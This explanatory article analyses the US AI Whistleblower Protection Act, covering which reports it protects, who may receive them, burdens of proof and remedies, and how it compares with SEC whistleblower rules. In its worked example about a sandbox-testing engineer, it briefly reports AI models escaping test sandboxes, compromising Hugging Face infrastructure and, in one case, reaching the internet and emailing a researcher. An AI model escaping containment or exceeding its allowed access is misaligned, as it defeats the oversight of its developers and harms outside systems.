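# The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act and whether it protects disclosures to third parties

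## What the bill is for and where it stands in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would prohibit employers from punishing people for reporting certain AI-related dangers and violations of law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced it in May 2025 with cosponsors from both parties. Congress has not passed it as a separate law, so its protections are not in effect.

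The bill would prohibit retaliation against people who make certain reports. Retaliation includes firing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or otherwise punishing someone because they made a report. Most American employment is "at will," which means an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason that no law forbids, or for no reason at all. An anti-retaliation law forbids dismissing a worker for making a report that the law covers. A worker dismissed for that reason can claim remedies such as getting the job back and lost pay.

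Whether an anti-retaliation law protects a report depends on who makes it, what it concerns and who receives it. A report that meets all these conditions is a protected disclosure. If it misses any of them, the employer can generally still fire the worker under the at-will rule, even when the motive is plainly retaliation. The recipient matters a good deal in AI, where a worried employee may well talk first to a lawyer, a nonprofit, an outside expert or a reporter. Anti-retaliation laws usually name the people and bodies who can safely be given a report, here called listed recipients. Anyone outside both the company and the official bodies on that list is a third party.

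### The existing patchwork

Congress has passed whistleblower laws industry by industry, often after a disaster or scandal, and has never passed one covering all private employees. The Department of Labor now enforces more than twenty of these laws, which protect airline mechanics, truck drivers, nuclear workers and others. Each law covers its own list of subjects. No federal whistleblower law is specifically about AI, so an AI worker has to rely on one written for something else, which may not fit the facts of their case.

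The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government staff. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even where nobody has broken a law, and the drafters of the AI bill adopted that phrase for private workers. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) say the wording has three decades of case law behind it. Their policy analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative, an organisation that backs the bill.

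Most private-sector whistleblower laws protect reports of particular legal violations. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, for example, covers people who report fraud against shareholders and certain related offences. An AI researcher could use it if their company had misled investors about safety, but not if they thought a model was dangerous and the company had told investors nothing false.

Sarbanes-Oxley also shows how much a whistleblower's protection can depend on a definition. Gitau and colleagues report that the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary and not by the listed parent company. People who had reported in good faith lost their cases for a reason unrelated to what they had reported. Congress extended the act to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court held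 in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors.

Two other federal laws are more relevant to AI work. One makes it a crime, with up to ten years in prison, to retaliate against someone who gives a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. It does not cover a worker who goes to a member of Congress, or whose concern is not an offence. The other protects employees of federal contractors and grantees, so it may help workers at AI companies that sell to the government if they report a kind of wrongdoing the law lists. Congress is still revising the protections for contractors' staff. According to the Congressional Record (2026), the Senate passed S. 4631 in May 2026 by unanimous consent, with no debate on the text. The bill is meant to protect these workers when a federal employee orders the reprisal.

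State laws vary as much. California's general statute, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees who tell a government agency, or someone in the company with authority over the matter, about what they reasonably believe to be a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. It covers violations of any kind of law, but not dangers that break no law.

California tried to fill that gap for AI with SB 53, its 2025 law on the most advanced models. The law protects reports of danger from a "catastrophic risk", which must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself. In both cases it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*,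 traced that narrowing to late amendments. A product engineer who found evidence of a catastrophic risk would have to rely on section 1102.5 instead and name a law that the company had broken.

New York's general statute is broader. Since 2022 it has covered former employees and independent contractors as well as current staff, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The worker must usually try to tell the employer before going to a public body. Texas has no comparable general statute for private employees, so two people doing the same job for the same company can have quite different legal protection for the same report if one works in New York and the other in Texas.

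In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that aims to block states from regulating AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026). An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state statute, but this one makes whistleblower protection that rests on state AI law less certain.

The federal bill would protect reports about breaches of federal law and about serious dangers, but most of the duties written specifically for AI developers are in state law, in California, New York, Colorado and elsewhere. Gitau and colleagues point out that a researcher who reports an employer for violating California's safety rules would therefore have no claim under the federal bill unless the researcher also showed such a danger. They want Congress to cover violations of state AI law and to add state regulators and attorneys general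 to the officials who can receive protected reports.

### How AI came into it

The immediate cause of the bill was a set of exit agreements at OpenAI. Departing employees had to promise never to disparage the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he stood to lose at nearly $2 million. No statute required OpenAI to back down, but it did so after press coverage made the terms an embarrassment, and Kokotajlo kept his freedom to speak.

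In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws protect reports of illegal acts and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to provide an anonymous channel to not only regulators but also the board and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and to tolerate public disclosure where other channels had failed.

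In 2024, Grassley wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about what his office describes as the alleged use of illegally restrictive non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid someone to reveal an employer's confidential information. He also asked about the company's employment, severance and non-disparagement terms. His 2025 bill would address both complaints in the open letter by covering serious dangers as well as violations and by stopping employers from using contracts to waive workers' rights under it. It would meet the letter's requests only in part, because it would protect reports to regulators and inside the company but does not list any independent organisation that could receive them or provide for going public.

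A dispute from January 2026 shows that retaliation can also be hard to prove. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies, and not for her objections. Nobody outside the company has established why she lost her job, so the public facts don't support Sayidali and colleagues' reading of the case as a sign that the pattern continues. The case does illustrate that a ban on retaliation does little for workers who have no workable way to prove the motive. For that proof, the bill adopts the burden of proof from the whistleblower law for airline workers.

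### The bill and its supporters

Senator Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) as S. 1792 on 15 May 2025. Two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz, joined him. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the House, H.R. 3460.

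In a press release of 2 June, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), Coons's office described the problem as restrictive severance agreements and NDAs that discourage disclosures "to the federal government, including Congress". Coons himself described it more broadly, complaining that technology companies know far more about the risks of their products than regulators, independent researchers and the public do. Of those three groups, the bill would protect workers' disclosures only to regulators, so researchers and the public would have to learn of a danger from regulators, Congress or the company.

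The Senate referred the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions because the bill is employment law. Grassley chairs a different committee, Judiciary, so he could not schedule a hearing or a vote on his own bill. Its supporters therefore appealed to Bill Cassidy, the Louisiana Republican who chairs the labor committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to him in June 2025, arguing that insiders had repeatedly warned of dangerous conduct before regulators did, and often before the conduct was illegal. *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law* (2025), a briefing for employers from the law firm Fisher Phillips, dates the letter to June 10.

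The signatories included the National Whistleblower Center, the Government Accountability Project, the Center for Democracy & Technology, Encode AI, Psst.org and The Signals Network. The last two are nonprofits that help workers who have something to disclose. They are intermediaries, meaning third parties that take a concern in confidence to advise on it or pass it on. The bill they endorsed does not include such organisations in its list of recipients.

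Opposition to the bill is harder to document. The sponsors' announcements unsurprisingly name no opponents. Gitau and colleagues criticize the bill in detail, but they want it passed, preferably in a stronger form. Neither source shows what AI companies think of it. Companies have little reason to attack a bill in public while it sits in committee, so the absence of a named opponent is poor evidence that they accept the bill.

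### The defense bill and the Great American AI Act

A bill that stalls in committee can still become law as part of another bill, usually the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense policy bill that Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. On 24 June 2026 Grassley, for himself and Coons, submitted amendment SA 6115 to S. 4784, the Senate's defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The Congressional Record (2026) states that the amendment "was ordered to lie on the table". This is the standard entry for an amendment that a senator has filed and the Senate has not yet taken up, and it does not mean the amendment was rejected. Senators filed more than 370 amendments to the same bill that day, all listed with a similar entry. Most such amendments never get a vote of their own.

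The list gives only numbers and sponsors, so it doesn't show whether SA 6115 keeps the same recipients for protected disclosures as S. 1792. That is the first thing to check if any of the amendment's language reaches the final defense bill. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) lists regulators, law enforcement agencies, the Attorney General, and any member or committee of Congress. Inside the company, it lists supervisors and colleagues whom the worker reasonably believes to have authority to deal with the problem. A small change to these recipients could affect whether a given report is protected. Gitau and colleagues, for example, propose protecting public disclosure where other reporting has failed or would be futile, or where the danger is imminent and serious. That clause would protect some reports to journalists that S. 1792 does not.

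Whistleblower protections could also become law through the Great American AI Act, a broad framework that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released in June 2026. It is a discussion draft, which members circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) covers topics ranging from employment forecasts for occupations sensitive to AI to the security of model weights, the files that hold a trained model, and it includes whistleblower provisions. Obernolte's part in both measures makes similar provisions likely, but the wording could still differ, so a worker could not assume that the draft would protect disclosures to all the same recipients as H.R. 3460.

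The draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), which also quotes a safety group's objection that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI. S. 1792 contains no such override. If the override covered the whistleblower sections of a law such as California's SB 53, workers there would lose a state protection and gain a federal one. Whether they would be better protected would depend on who can receive disclosures under each law and how each defines danger.

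### Status in December 2026

PolicySoup's *S. 1792 (119th) Congressional Activities*, an unofficial tracker, shows S. 1792 still in the labor committee, with no hearing or other activity. Of the AI bills selected for Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), only the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers intimate images published without consent, was listed as enacted by 3 August.

The defense bill is further along. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared two versions in mid-October, one passed by the full House and one from the Senate Armed Services Committee. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, later called the bill "almost done". It is unconfirmed whether the Senate voted on SA 6115 or whether the final text includes it. Only the final text can show whether the amendment was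 included, even if there was no recorded vote on it, because leaders often adopt uncontested amendments in one large package, and negotiators for the two chambers can add language when they reconcile their versions. If the final text has a whistleblower section, that section's own definitions and rules on who can receive disclosures will apply once the bill becomes law, whatever S. 1792 provides.

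S. 1792 and H.R. 3460 will expire if Congress has not passed them by 3 January 2027, when the 119th Congress ends. Supporters would then have to introduce a new bill, with the same text or a revised one, and start again in committee. Until some version becomes law, an AI worker who reports a danger has only the existing patchwork of whistleblower laws to rely on.

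## Checking whether a report is protected under the bill

Suppose an engineer at a large AI company runs cybersecurity tests, setting a model hacking tasks inside a sealed-off environment, or sandbox, to find out how dangerous the model is. The engineer believes the model could break out, as others have. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The engineer warns the company's head of security, writes to a member of Congress a week later, and loses their job within the month.

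Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face escape to illustrate the kind of warning that S. 1792 would protect. They are probably right, but the engineer giving the warning would have to meet several separate tests, and the bill's wording makes some of them harder to meet than they first appear.

### The worker and the employer

The bill would protect a "covered individual", which includes current and former employees and independent contractors. An "employer" is any person or business in commerce that pays a covered individual for work. It can be any size and doesn't have to develop AI. The engineer is on the payroll, so the engineer and the company clearly meet these definitions.

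These checks are harder for outside testers. AI companies often let independent evaluation organisations examine a model before release, and Gitau and colleagues point out that many of these arrangements are unpaid partnerships. A researcher at such an organisation might be the first to notice that a developer had reported its test results selectively. Because the developer doesn't pay the researcher, it isn't their employer under the bill and could cut off their access in retaliation. The bill would forbid the evaluation organisation, as the employer, to fire the researcher, but it is the developer that has a motive to retaliate.

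Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement with the company. That would cover most invited testers but not academics who probe a public model without permission, a group that Sayidali and colleagues also worry about.

### The subject of the report

A sandbox that fails to contain a model is probably not an "AI security vulnerability", the first of the bill's two categories. The U.S. Senate text defines the term as a security lapse that could allow state-of-the-art AI to be "acquired by a person" through theft or other means. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, take this to mean the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models, which are not legally persons, gained access to another company's computers, but nobody acquired the models.

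The engineer's report could fall into this category if the same flaw might also let an intruder copy the weights, or let the model copy itself to a server that an outsider controls. The report should mention either possibility, because the definition covers lapses that "could potentially" lead to an acquisition. An engineer who is worried only about what the model might do after it escapes would have to rely on the other category, the "AI violation".

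An AI violation can be a breach of federal law connected with AI, but this doesn't clearly cover a model's escape either. Federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally break into computers, which a company has not obviously done if its model escapes by accident. There is also no obvious federal containment rule to cite. In August 2026, Representative Suhas Subramanyam was still trying to add containment language to a pending AI bill in response to the Hugging Face incident (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

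Breaches of state AI law don't count as violations under the bill. Gitau and colleagues argue for including them, noting that the statute for federal employees protects reports about a violation of "any law", state or federal, but they concede that a federal remedy for reporting state violations would bring doctrinal complications. Breaking the company's own rules doesn't count by itself either. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin would add failures to follow internal safety protocols, and cites concerns that OpenAI rushed its testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024. If the engineer's company had skipped its own containment checklist, the lapse would be useful evidence of a danger but not a violation.

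The engineer therefore has to rely on the second kind of AI violation, a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger from AI. The danger must be "substantial and specific" and must threaten national security or the public's health or safety. It can come from the development of AI as well as its use, so a danger from a model still in testing qualifies.

Bullock and Arnold expect that the words "substantial and specific" would exclude fears of highly speculative future harm. The phrase comes from cases about federal employees, in which courts consider how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. A report that said only "This model is too powerful" would probably fail, but one that named the model, the software flaw it could exploit and the outside systems it could then reach would have a much better chance. The engineer could also cite earlier incidents, which make such a warning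 harder for an employer to dismiss as science fiction. Fortune (2026) described earlier escapes by one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, and one by Anthropic's Mythos model, which got onto the internet during safety testing and emailed a researcher.

### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Gitau and colleagues' main objection to the bill's scope is to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which they say appears in no other federal whistleblower law. They argue that it creates a double burden, because the worker would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company responded inadequately. The bill does not define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost any measure it had taken, however cosmetic, and argue that the worker had no violation to report.

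The bill would protect information about conduct that the worker "reasonably believes" is an AI violation, and that standard applies to the company's response as well as the danger. The engineer would need good grounds for thinking the response inadequate, but would not have to prove that it was. Under similar laws, courts usually ask whether the worker really held the belief and whether someone with the same training and information could reasonably have held it. An engineer could still meet this test if the company had repaired the sandbox the week before and the engineer had no way of knowing. Luskin's description of the standard as good faith makes it sound a little easier to meet than it is, because a sincere belief would also have to be reasonable.

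The phrase causes more trouble over timing, because a company cannot fail to respond to a danger it doesn't know about. Read literally, the bill would not cover the engineer's first message to the head of security if it reported a flaw that nobody else had noticed. A court might well reject that reading, since the bill deliberately protects internal reports. But an employer could argue for it, and there is no case law on the phrase.

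The engineer would be in a stronger position if the company already knew about the OpenAI escape and had kept testing with the same weakness. It would help to write down both what the model could do and what the company has or hasn't done about it. A second report, sent after the company has answered the first, would be even safer.

The phrase could serve to stop workers from claiming protection for reports about dangers that the company is already handling well. The reasonable-belief and "substantial and specific" tests would not screen out all of those reports, since a danger can be real even when the company is handling it well. Still, deleting the phrase, as Gitau and colleagues propose, seems better than leaving it unclear whether the first internal warning is protected.

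### The act and the recipient

The bill would protect only a "lawful act" of reporting, and it does not define "lawful". Describing the flaw to a member of Congress is probably lawful, but downloading the model's weights to prove that the flaw exists might not be. The company could then say that it fired the engineer for the download.

Both of the engineer's recipients are on the bill's list. Any member of Congress counts, whether or not they sit on a relevant committee, and the engineer can reasonably believe that the head of security has authority to deal with the problem. A friend on another team or a journalist would not count.

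The bill may already protect reports to state regulators, which Gitau and colleagues ask Congress to add. S. 1792 refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency", while a nearly identical clause in the anti-money-laundering law (*AMLA 31 U.S.C. 5323 (g)(j)*) refers to "a Federal regulatory or law enforcement agency". Because S. 1792 omits "Federal", workers can argue that state agencies count. No court has considered this argument, and a worker can avoid the question by reporting to a federal agency.

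The bill would also protect someone who testifies or assists in an official investigation. It does not expressly protect someone who helps a colleague make a report or refuses an order. If the engineer simply declined to run the next test, the bill would not clearly prevent the company from firing them for it.

### Proving the reason for the dismissal

The last test is whether the company punished the engineer "because of" the report. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill adopts the burdens of proof in the airline whistleblower law, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b). The engineer must show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the punishment. The company then wins only if it proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing without the report.

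Sarbanes-Oxley uses the same burdens, and the leading case on them is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew his reports, and UBS fired him soon afterwards. The court held unanimously that it was enough for Murray to prove that UBS treated him worse because he reported the pressure, and that he did not also have to prove "retaliatory intent", by which it meant something like animosity.

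Murray still lost his jury award of about $900,000. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled 2–1 that the trial judge had defined a contributing factor too loosely, as anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The court held that the report must actually help cause the dismissal. It reasoned that when a company consults a lawyer before firing a whistleblower, the report has affected the process but may have done nothing to bring about the firing. Appeals courts elsewhere have used the looser wording, though the Second Circuit said that none of them had considered whether it was suitable for a jury. In November 2025, more than 13 years after UBS fired Murray, the Supreme Court declined to intervene, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fired UBS Strategist Rejected by Supreme Court on Whistleblowing* (2025).

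The engineer was dismissed soon after reporting, which is usually good evidence of retaliation under either version. Gitau and colleagues would go further and copy a California rule, under which the law presumes retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report. The employer could still rebut that presumption.

A possible gap in the bill may matter more. The bill applies the contributing-factor test to complaints at the Department of Labor, but its clause on federal court cases does not mention burdens of proof. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies those burdens in court. An employer could argue that S. 1792 therefore leaves court cases under the ordinary meaning of "because of". In *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), an age discrimination case, the Supreme Court read that phrase to require proof that the employer would not have acted but for the worker's age. The engineer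 could reply that Congress would be unlikely to change the test partway through the same claim. That reading is more sensible, but Congress could settle the question by adding one sentence to the bill.

Gitau and colleagues note that the bill doesn't mention immigration status, although many AI workers depend on an employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. A refusal to renew sponsorship might count as discrimination "in any other manner". But someone on an H-1B visa, the most common kind for these jobs, normally has no more than 60 days after a dismissal to find another sponsor or change status, and the bill provides no way to pause that period. Gitau and colleagues want the government to grant whistleblowers work authorisation and a stay of removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint is pending.

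### Filing a claim

The engineer would first have to file a complaint with the Department of Labor within 90 days of the retaliation. S. 1792 sets no deadline of its own for this step, but it adopts the procedures of section 42121(b), which include the 90-day limit. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) is the Labor Department agency that investigates these complaints, and its *Procedures for the Handling of Retaliation Complaints Under the Anti-Money Laundering Act* (2025) confirms this reading for a law with almost the same wording.

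The complaint must make at least a basic case that the report contributed to the dismissal, or the department will reject it without investigating. Otherwise the department has 60 days to investigate and hear the employer's side. If it finds reasonable cause to believe the worker, it issues a preliminary order that can include reinstatement. Either side then has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before an administrative law judge. An objection suspends the other remedies but not reinstatement.

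Gitau and colleagues criticise the bill for offering relief only after a worker wins, and they want to add injunctions. The preliminary order partly addresses this concern, but it could be hard to enforce against a company that defies it, because the enforcement clauses of section 42121(b) refer to final orders.

If the department has not issued a final decision within 180 days, and the worker has not delayed the case in bad faith, the worker can take it to a federal district court. A contested case is likely to pass that limit, because the statute allows 60 days for the investigation, 30 for objections and 120 for a decision after the hearing, a total of 210 days without the hearing itself. OSHA's *District court jurisdiction of retaliation complaints* provides that, under the money-laundering law, the court considers the case afresh and either side can have a jury. S. 1792 would give the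 same right to a jury and would prevent an employer from using an arbitration agreement to keep the claim out of court.

The bill then sets three time limits for the court case:

- six years after the retaliation
- three years after the worker knew, or should have known, the important facts
- ten years after the retaliation, in all circumstances

The bill joins the first two time limits with only the word "or". Gitau and colleagues read this as "whichever is later", and the ten-year limit supports that reading, since it would have no effect if every case had to start within six years. But the sentence forbids a case brought after six years *or* after three years of knowledge, which could just as easily mean that the earlier limit applies. S. 1792 also lacks the words "whichever occurs last", which appear in the False Claims Act, a fraud law with the same three periods. Someone who loses their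 job usually knows the main facts that day, so the engineer should plan on three years.

These longer limits would not help a worker who missed the 90-day deadline, because the bill lets workers go to court only after filing a complaint with the Labor Department. An engineer who waited four months to file could lose the claim while apparently still having years to sue. Gitau and colleagues' table of the bill's strengths lists the six-, three- and ten-year limits but omits the 90-day deadline.

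### What the engineer could recover

A worker who won would get the job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. The Labor Department or the court could add any other appropriate remedy.

For AI workers, the amount depends heavily on equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at Anthropic, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. Suppose the engineer earned $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and was out of work for 18 months. Lost pay would be $835,500, including $417,750 in cash. The figures below leave out interest and assume no other earnings, which would normally reduce back pay.

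| Treatment of equity | Cash, doubled | Equity | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Excluded | $835,500 | $0 | about $0.84 million |
| Paid once, as ordinary damages | $835,500 | $417,750 | about $1.25 million |
| Doubled, as back pay | $835,500 | $835,500 | about $1.67 million |

The bill does not define back pay, and there is little case law. Courts have allowed workers to recover lost stock options as damages in employment disputes, but have also called such losses speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a California appeals court held that stock options are not "wages". That ruling concerned California law and would not bind a federal court deciding what back pay means, but an employer would surely cite it. Shares in a private company are also hard to value, because workers can often sell them only when the company arranges a sale. Unvested shares add uncertainty because the worker would have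 received them only by staying in the job.

Gitau and colleagues think the bill probably covers vested equity and may cover unvested equity. They suggest adding equity expressly to the definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues instead suggest treating it as retaliation to take equity back from a whistleblower. That would deal more directly with threats like the one in OpenAI's exit agreements. The bill's ban on "post-employment" discrimination might already cover such a threat if the company made it because of a protected report.

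Even the largest figure in the table would be a minor expense for a leading AI company. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose a civil penalty of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each violation, plus criminal penalties for individuals who knowingly retaliate. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million per violation, about 30 times what the engineer could recover in double back pay.

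## How the bill compares with the SEC's whistleblower rules

S. 1792 copies much of its wording from two financial laws. Section 806 of the *Sarbanes Oxley Act (SOX)* forbids public companies to punish employees who report fraud. In 2010, Dodd-Frank added a second scheme (*§ 78u–6* of the U.S. Code) for people who report violations of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the sale of shares and other investments. Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC also pays some whistleblowers and prohibits contracts that discourage people from contacting it.

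| | S. 1792 | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | Dodd-Frank and SEC rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | Breaches of federal law connected with AI, serious AI dangers, security lapses | Mail, wire, bank and securities fraud; breaches of SEC rules; fraud against shareholders | Possible violations of securities law |
| Who has protection from retaliation | Current and former employees and contractors of any employer | Employees of public companies and of their subsidiaries and contractors | Employees who have reported to the SEC in writing |
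| Report made only inside the company | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Route to court | Labor Department within 90 days, court after a further 180 | Labor Department within 180 days, court after a further 180 | Directly to court |
| Back pay | Double | Single | Double |
| Cash award | None | None | 10 to 30% of the money collected, if sanctions exceed $1 million |
| Anonymous reports through a lawyer | No provision | No provision | Allowed |
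| Duty to keep the worker's identity confidential | None | None | Binds the SEC |
| Dedicated whistleblower office | None | None | Required by statute |
| Agreements that silence workers | Cannot waive the worker's rights | Cannot waive the worker's rights | Illegal in themselves if they impede reports to the SEC |

### What a worker can report, and to whom

The bill's main advantage is that it would protect warnings about dangers that break no law. In *The Future of AI Regulation*, an article for the National Whistleblower Center, Smulison calls this category "particularly significant" because AI may create serious risks before lawmakers have prohibited anything. Neither financial law would cover the engineer's warning about the sandbox unless the company had deceived someone about the danger.

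The bill also overlaps with the financial laws because it covers any breach of federal law related to AI, including defrauding investors about a model's safety. A worker at a private AI company who told only a supervisor about such fraud would have a claim under S. 1792, but probably none under Dodd-Frank or Sarbanes-Oxley, which mainly covers public companies.

Under a 2018 Supreme Court decision, Dodd-Frank would not help that worker. Paul Somers, a vice president at a property company, had complained to senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he had told the SEC. The court ruled 9–0 that Dodd-Frank's ban on retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC, according to SCOTUSblog's *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers*. The statute defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information "to the Commission". Somers had also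 missed the deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint.

The SEC's earlier rules protected people who reported only internally, but the agency rewrote them in 2020 to match the decision. The current Rule 21F-2, reproduced by FindLaw, protects workers only if they give the SEC information in writing before the retaliation. The internal complaint can still come first. Someone who complains to a manager on Monday and writes to the SEC on Wednesday can sue over a dismissal on Friday, even if Monday's complaint was the reason for it. Both reports must concern the same subject, and the internal one must be of a kind that Sarbanes-Oxley or another law under the SEC's jurisdiction protects. The second condition may exclude many complaints at private companies.

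S. 1792 follows Sarbanes-Oxley here, and its list of recipients is almost identical. An AI worker who, like Somers, had told only senior managers would not lose protection for that reason.

### Deadlines and remedies

The bill takes its procedure from Sarbanes-Oxley and its time limits for going to court from Dodd-Frank, which is why the procedure and the limits fit together badly. Dodd-Frank has the same three limits, with the same unclear "or", but they make sense there because the worker can sue without first complaining to an agency. The bill's 90-day deadline for complaining to the Labor Department is half what Sarbanes-Oxley allows. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, says the time limit for filing a claim is at least three years and doesn't mention the 90-day deadline.

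S. 1792 would provide better remedies than either Sarbanes-Oxley or Dodd-Frank. Sarbanes-Oxley provides back pay plus compensation for other losses, while Dodd-Frank doubles the back pay but otherwise lists only reinstatement and legal costs. The bill would provide both double back pay and compensation for other losses. Like Sarbanes-Oxley, it would also ban forced arbitration. Dodd-Frank's whistleblower section has no such ban, and federal appeals courts have sent claims under it to arbitration.

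S. 1792 omits a sentence, found in both financial laws, that preserves the worker's rights under other federal and state laws. National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025), published six days before Grassley introduced the bill, listed this protection among seven things an AI whistleblower law should have. Courts don't usually interpret such an omission as cancelling state claims, but an employer could argue that it does. The drafters could easily copy the sentence from either law.

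### Awards, anonymity and a place to report

Under Dodd-Frank, the SEC must pay an award to someone who voluntarily provides original information that leads to a successful case with sanctions above $1 million. If the SEC collected $20 million, the award would be between $2 million and $6 million. The recipient need not have suffered retaliation or even worked for the company. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the SEC has rewarded outsiders for years.

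SEC whistleblower payments vary widely from year to year. In fiscal 2026 the SEC made 65 awards worth more than $158 million, up from $60 million the year before, according to *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The law firm Outten & Golden puts the 2024 total at $255 million.

Congress could not copy this scheme directly for reports of danger, because an SEC award is a share of what a lawbreaker pays, and a danger that breaks no law produces no fine to share. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto says that Congress typically provides awards when it sets standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. The firm represents whistleblowers, and its founding partner Stephen Kohn also chairs the National Whistleblower Center, so the two organizations' views are not independent. Lawyers in this field commonly take a share of their clients' awards, so the firm's support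 for a bill without awards runs somewhat against its financial interest. The bill would, however, make losing employers pay workers' legal fees.

As another incentive, Gitau and colleagues suggest letting a whistleblower's equity vest early as part of the remedy. Early vesting would not depend on a fine, but it would help only workers who had suffered retaliation and won their cases.

Confidentiality protections would be easier to add to the bill. Dodd-Frank lets whistleblowers report anonymously through a lawyer and claim an award, but they must reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays. The SEC must not release information that could reasonably identify a whistleblower, with exceptions such as disclosure to a defendant in a public case. S. 1792 would impose no similar duty on anyone who receives a report. This is a serious omission because employers can retaliate more easily when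 they know who made a report.

Congress also required the SEC to set up a separate whistleblower office. S. 1792 would leave the engineer to work out who "the appropriate regulatory official" is for a model that can escape its sandbox. The bill would have the Department of Labor handle retaliation complaints, though Lee (2025), in *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers*, credits the bill with "clear reporting guidelines to the Department of Labor" for disclosing AI vulnerabilities. A warning sent to the department might count as a report to a regulatory agency, but the bill would not require anyone there to investigate the danger.

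### Rule 21F-17

The SEC's Rule 21F-17, in effect since August 2011, forbids "any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to prevent such a communication. *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, the rule's text in the eCFR, makes an exception for certain agreements that protect confidential information obtained through the legal representation of a client.

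The SEC's staff interpret the rule broadly. According to the SEC's *Whistleblower Protections* (2024), an attempt to impede a report can break the rule even if it fails. The rule also applies to private companies and to anyone who tries to silence a customer or investor. A contract that restricts reports may break the rule even if it contains a sentence permitting them. The video game company Activision Blizzard told departing employees that they could report to government agencies, but its separation agreements also required them to notify the company if an agency asked them for information. In 2023, the SEC charged the company with violating the rule. Internal policies can break the rule too. The compliance manual at the brokerage Guggenheim Securities barred staff from contacting a regulator without approval from the legal or compliance department.

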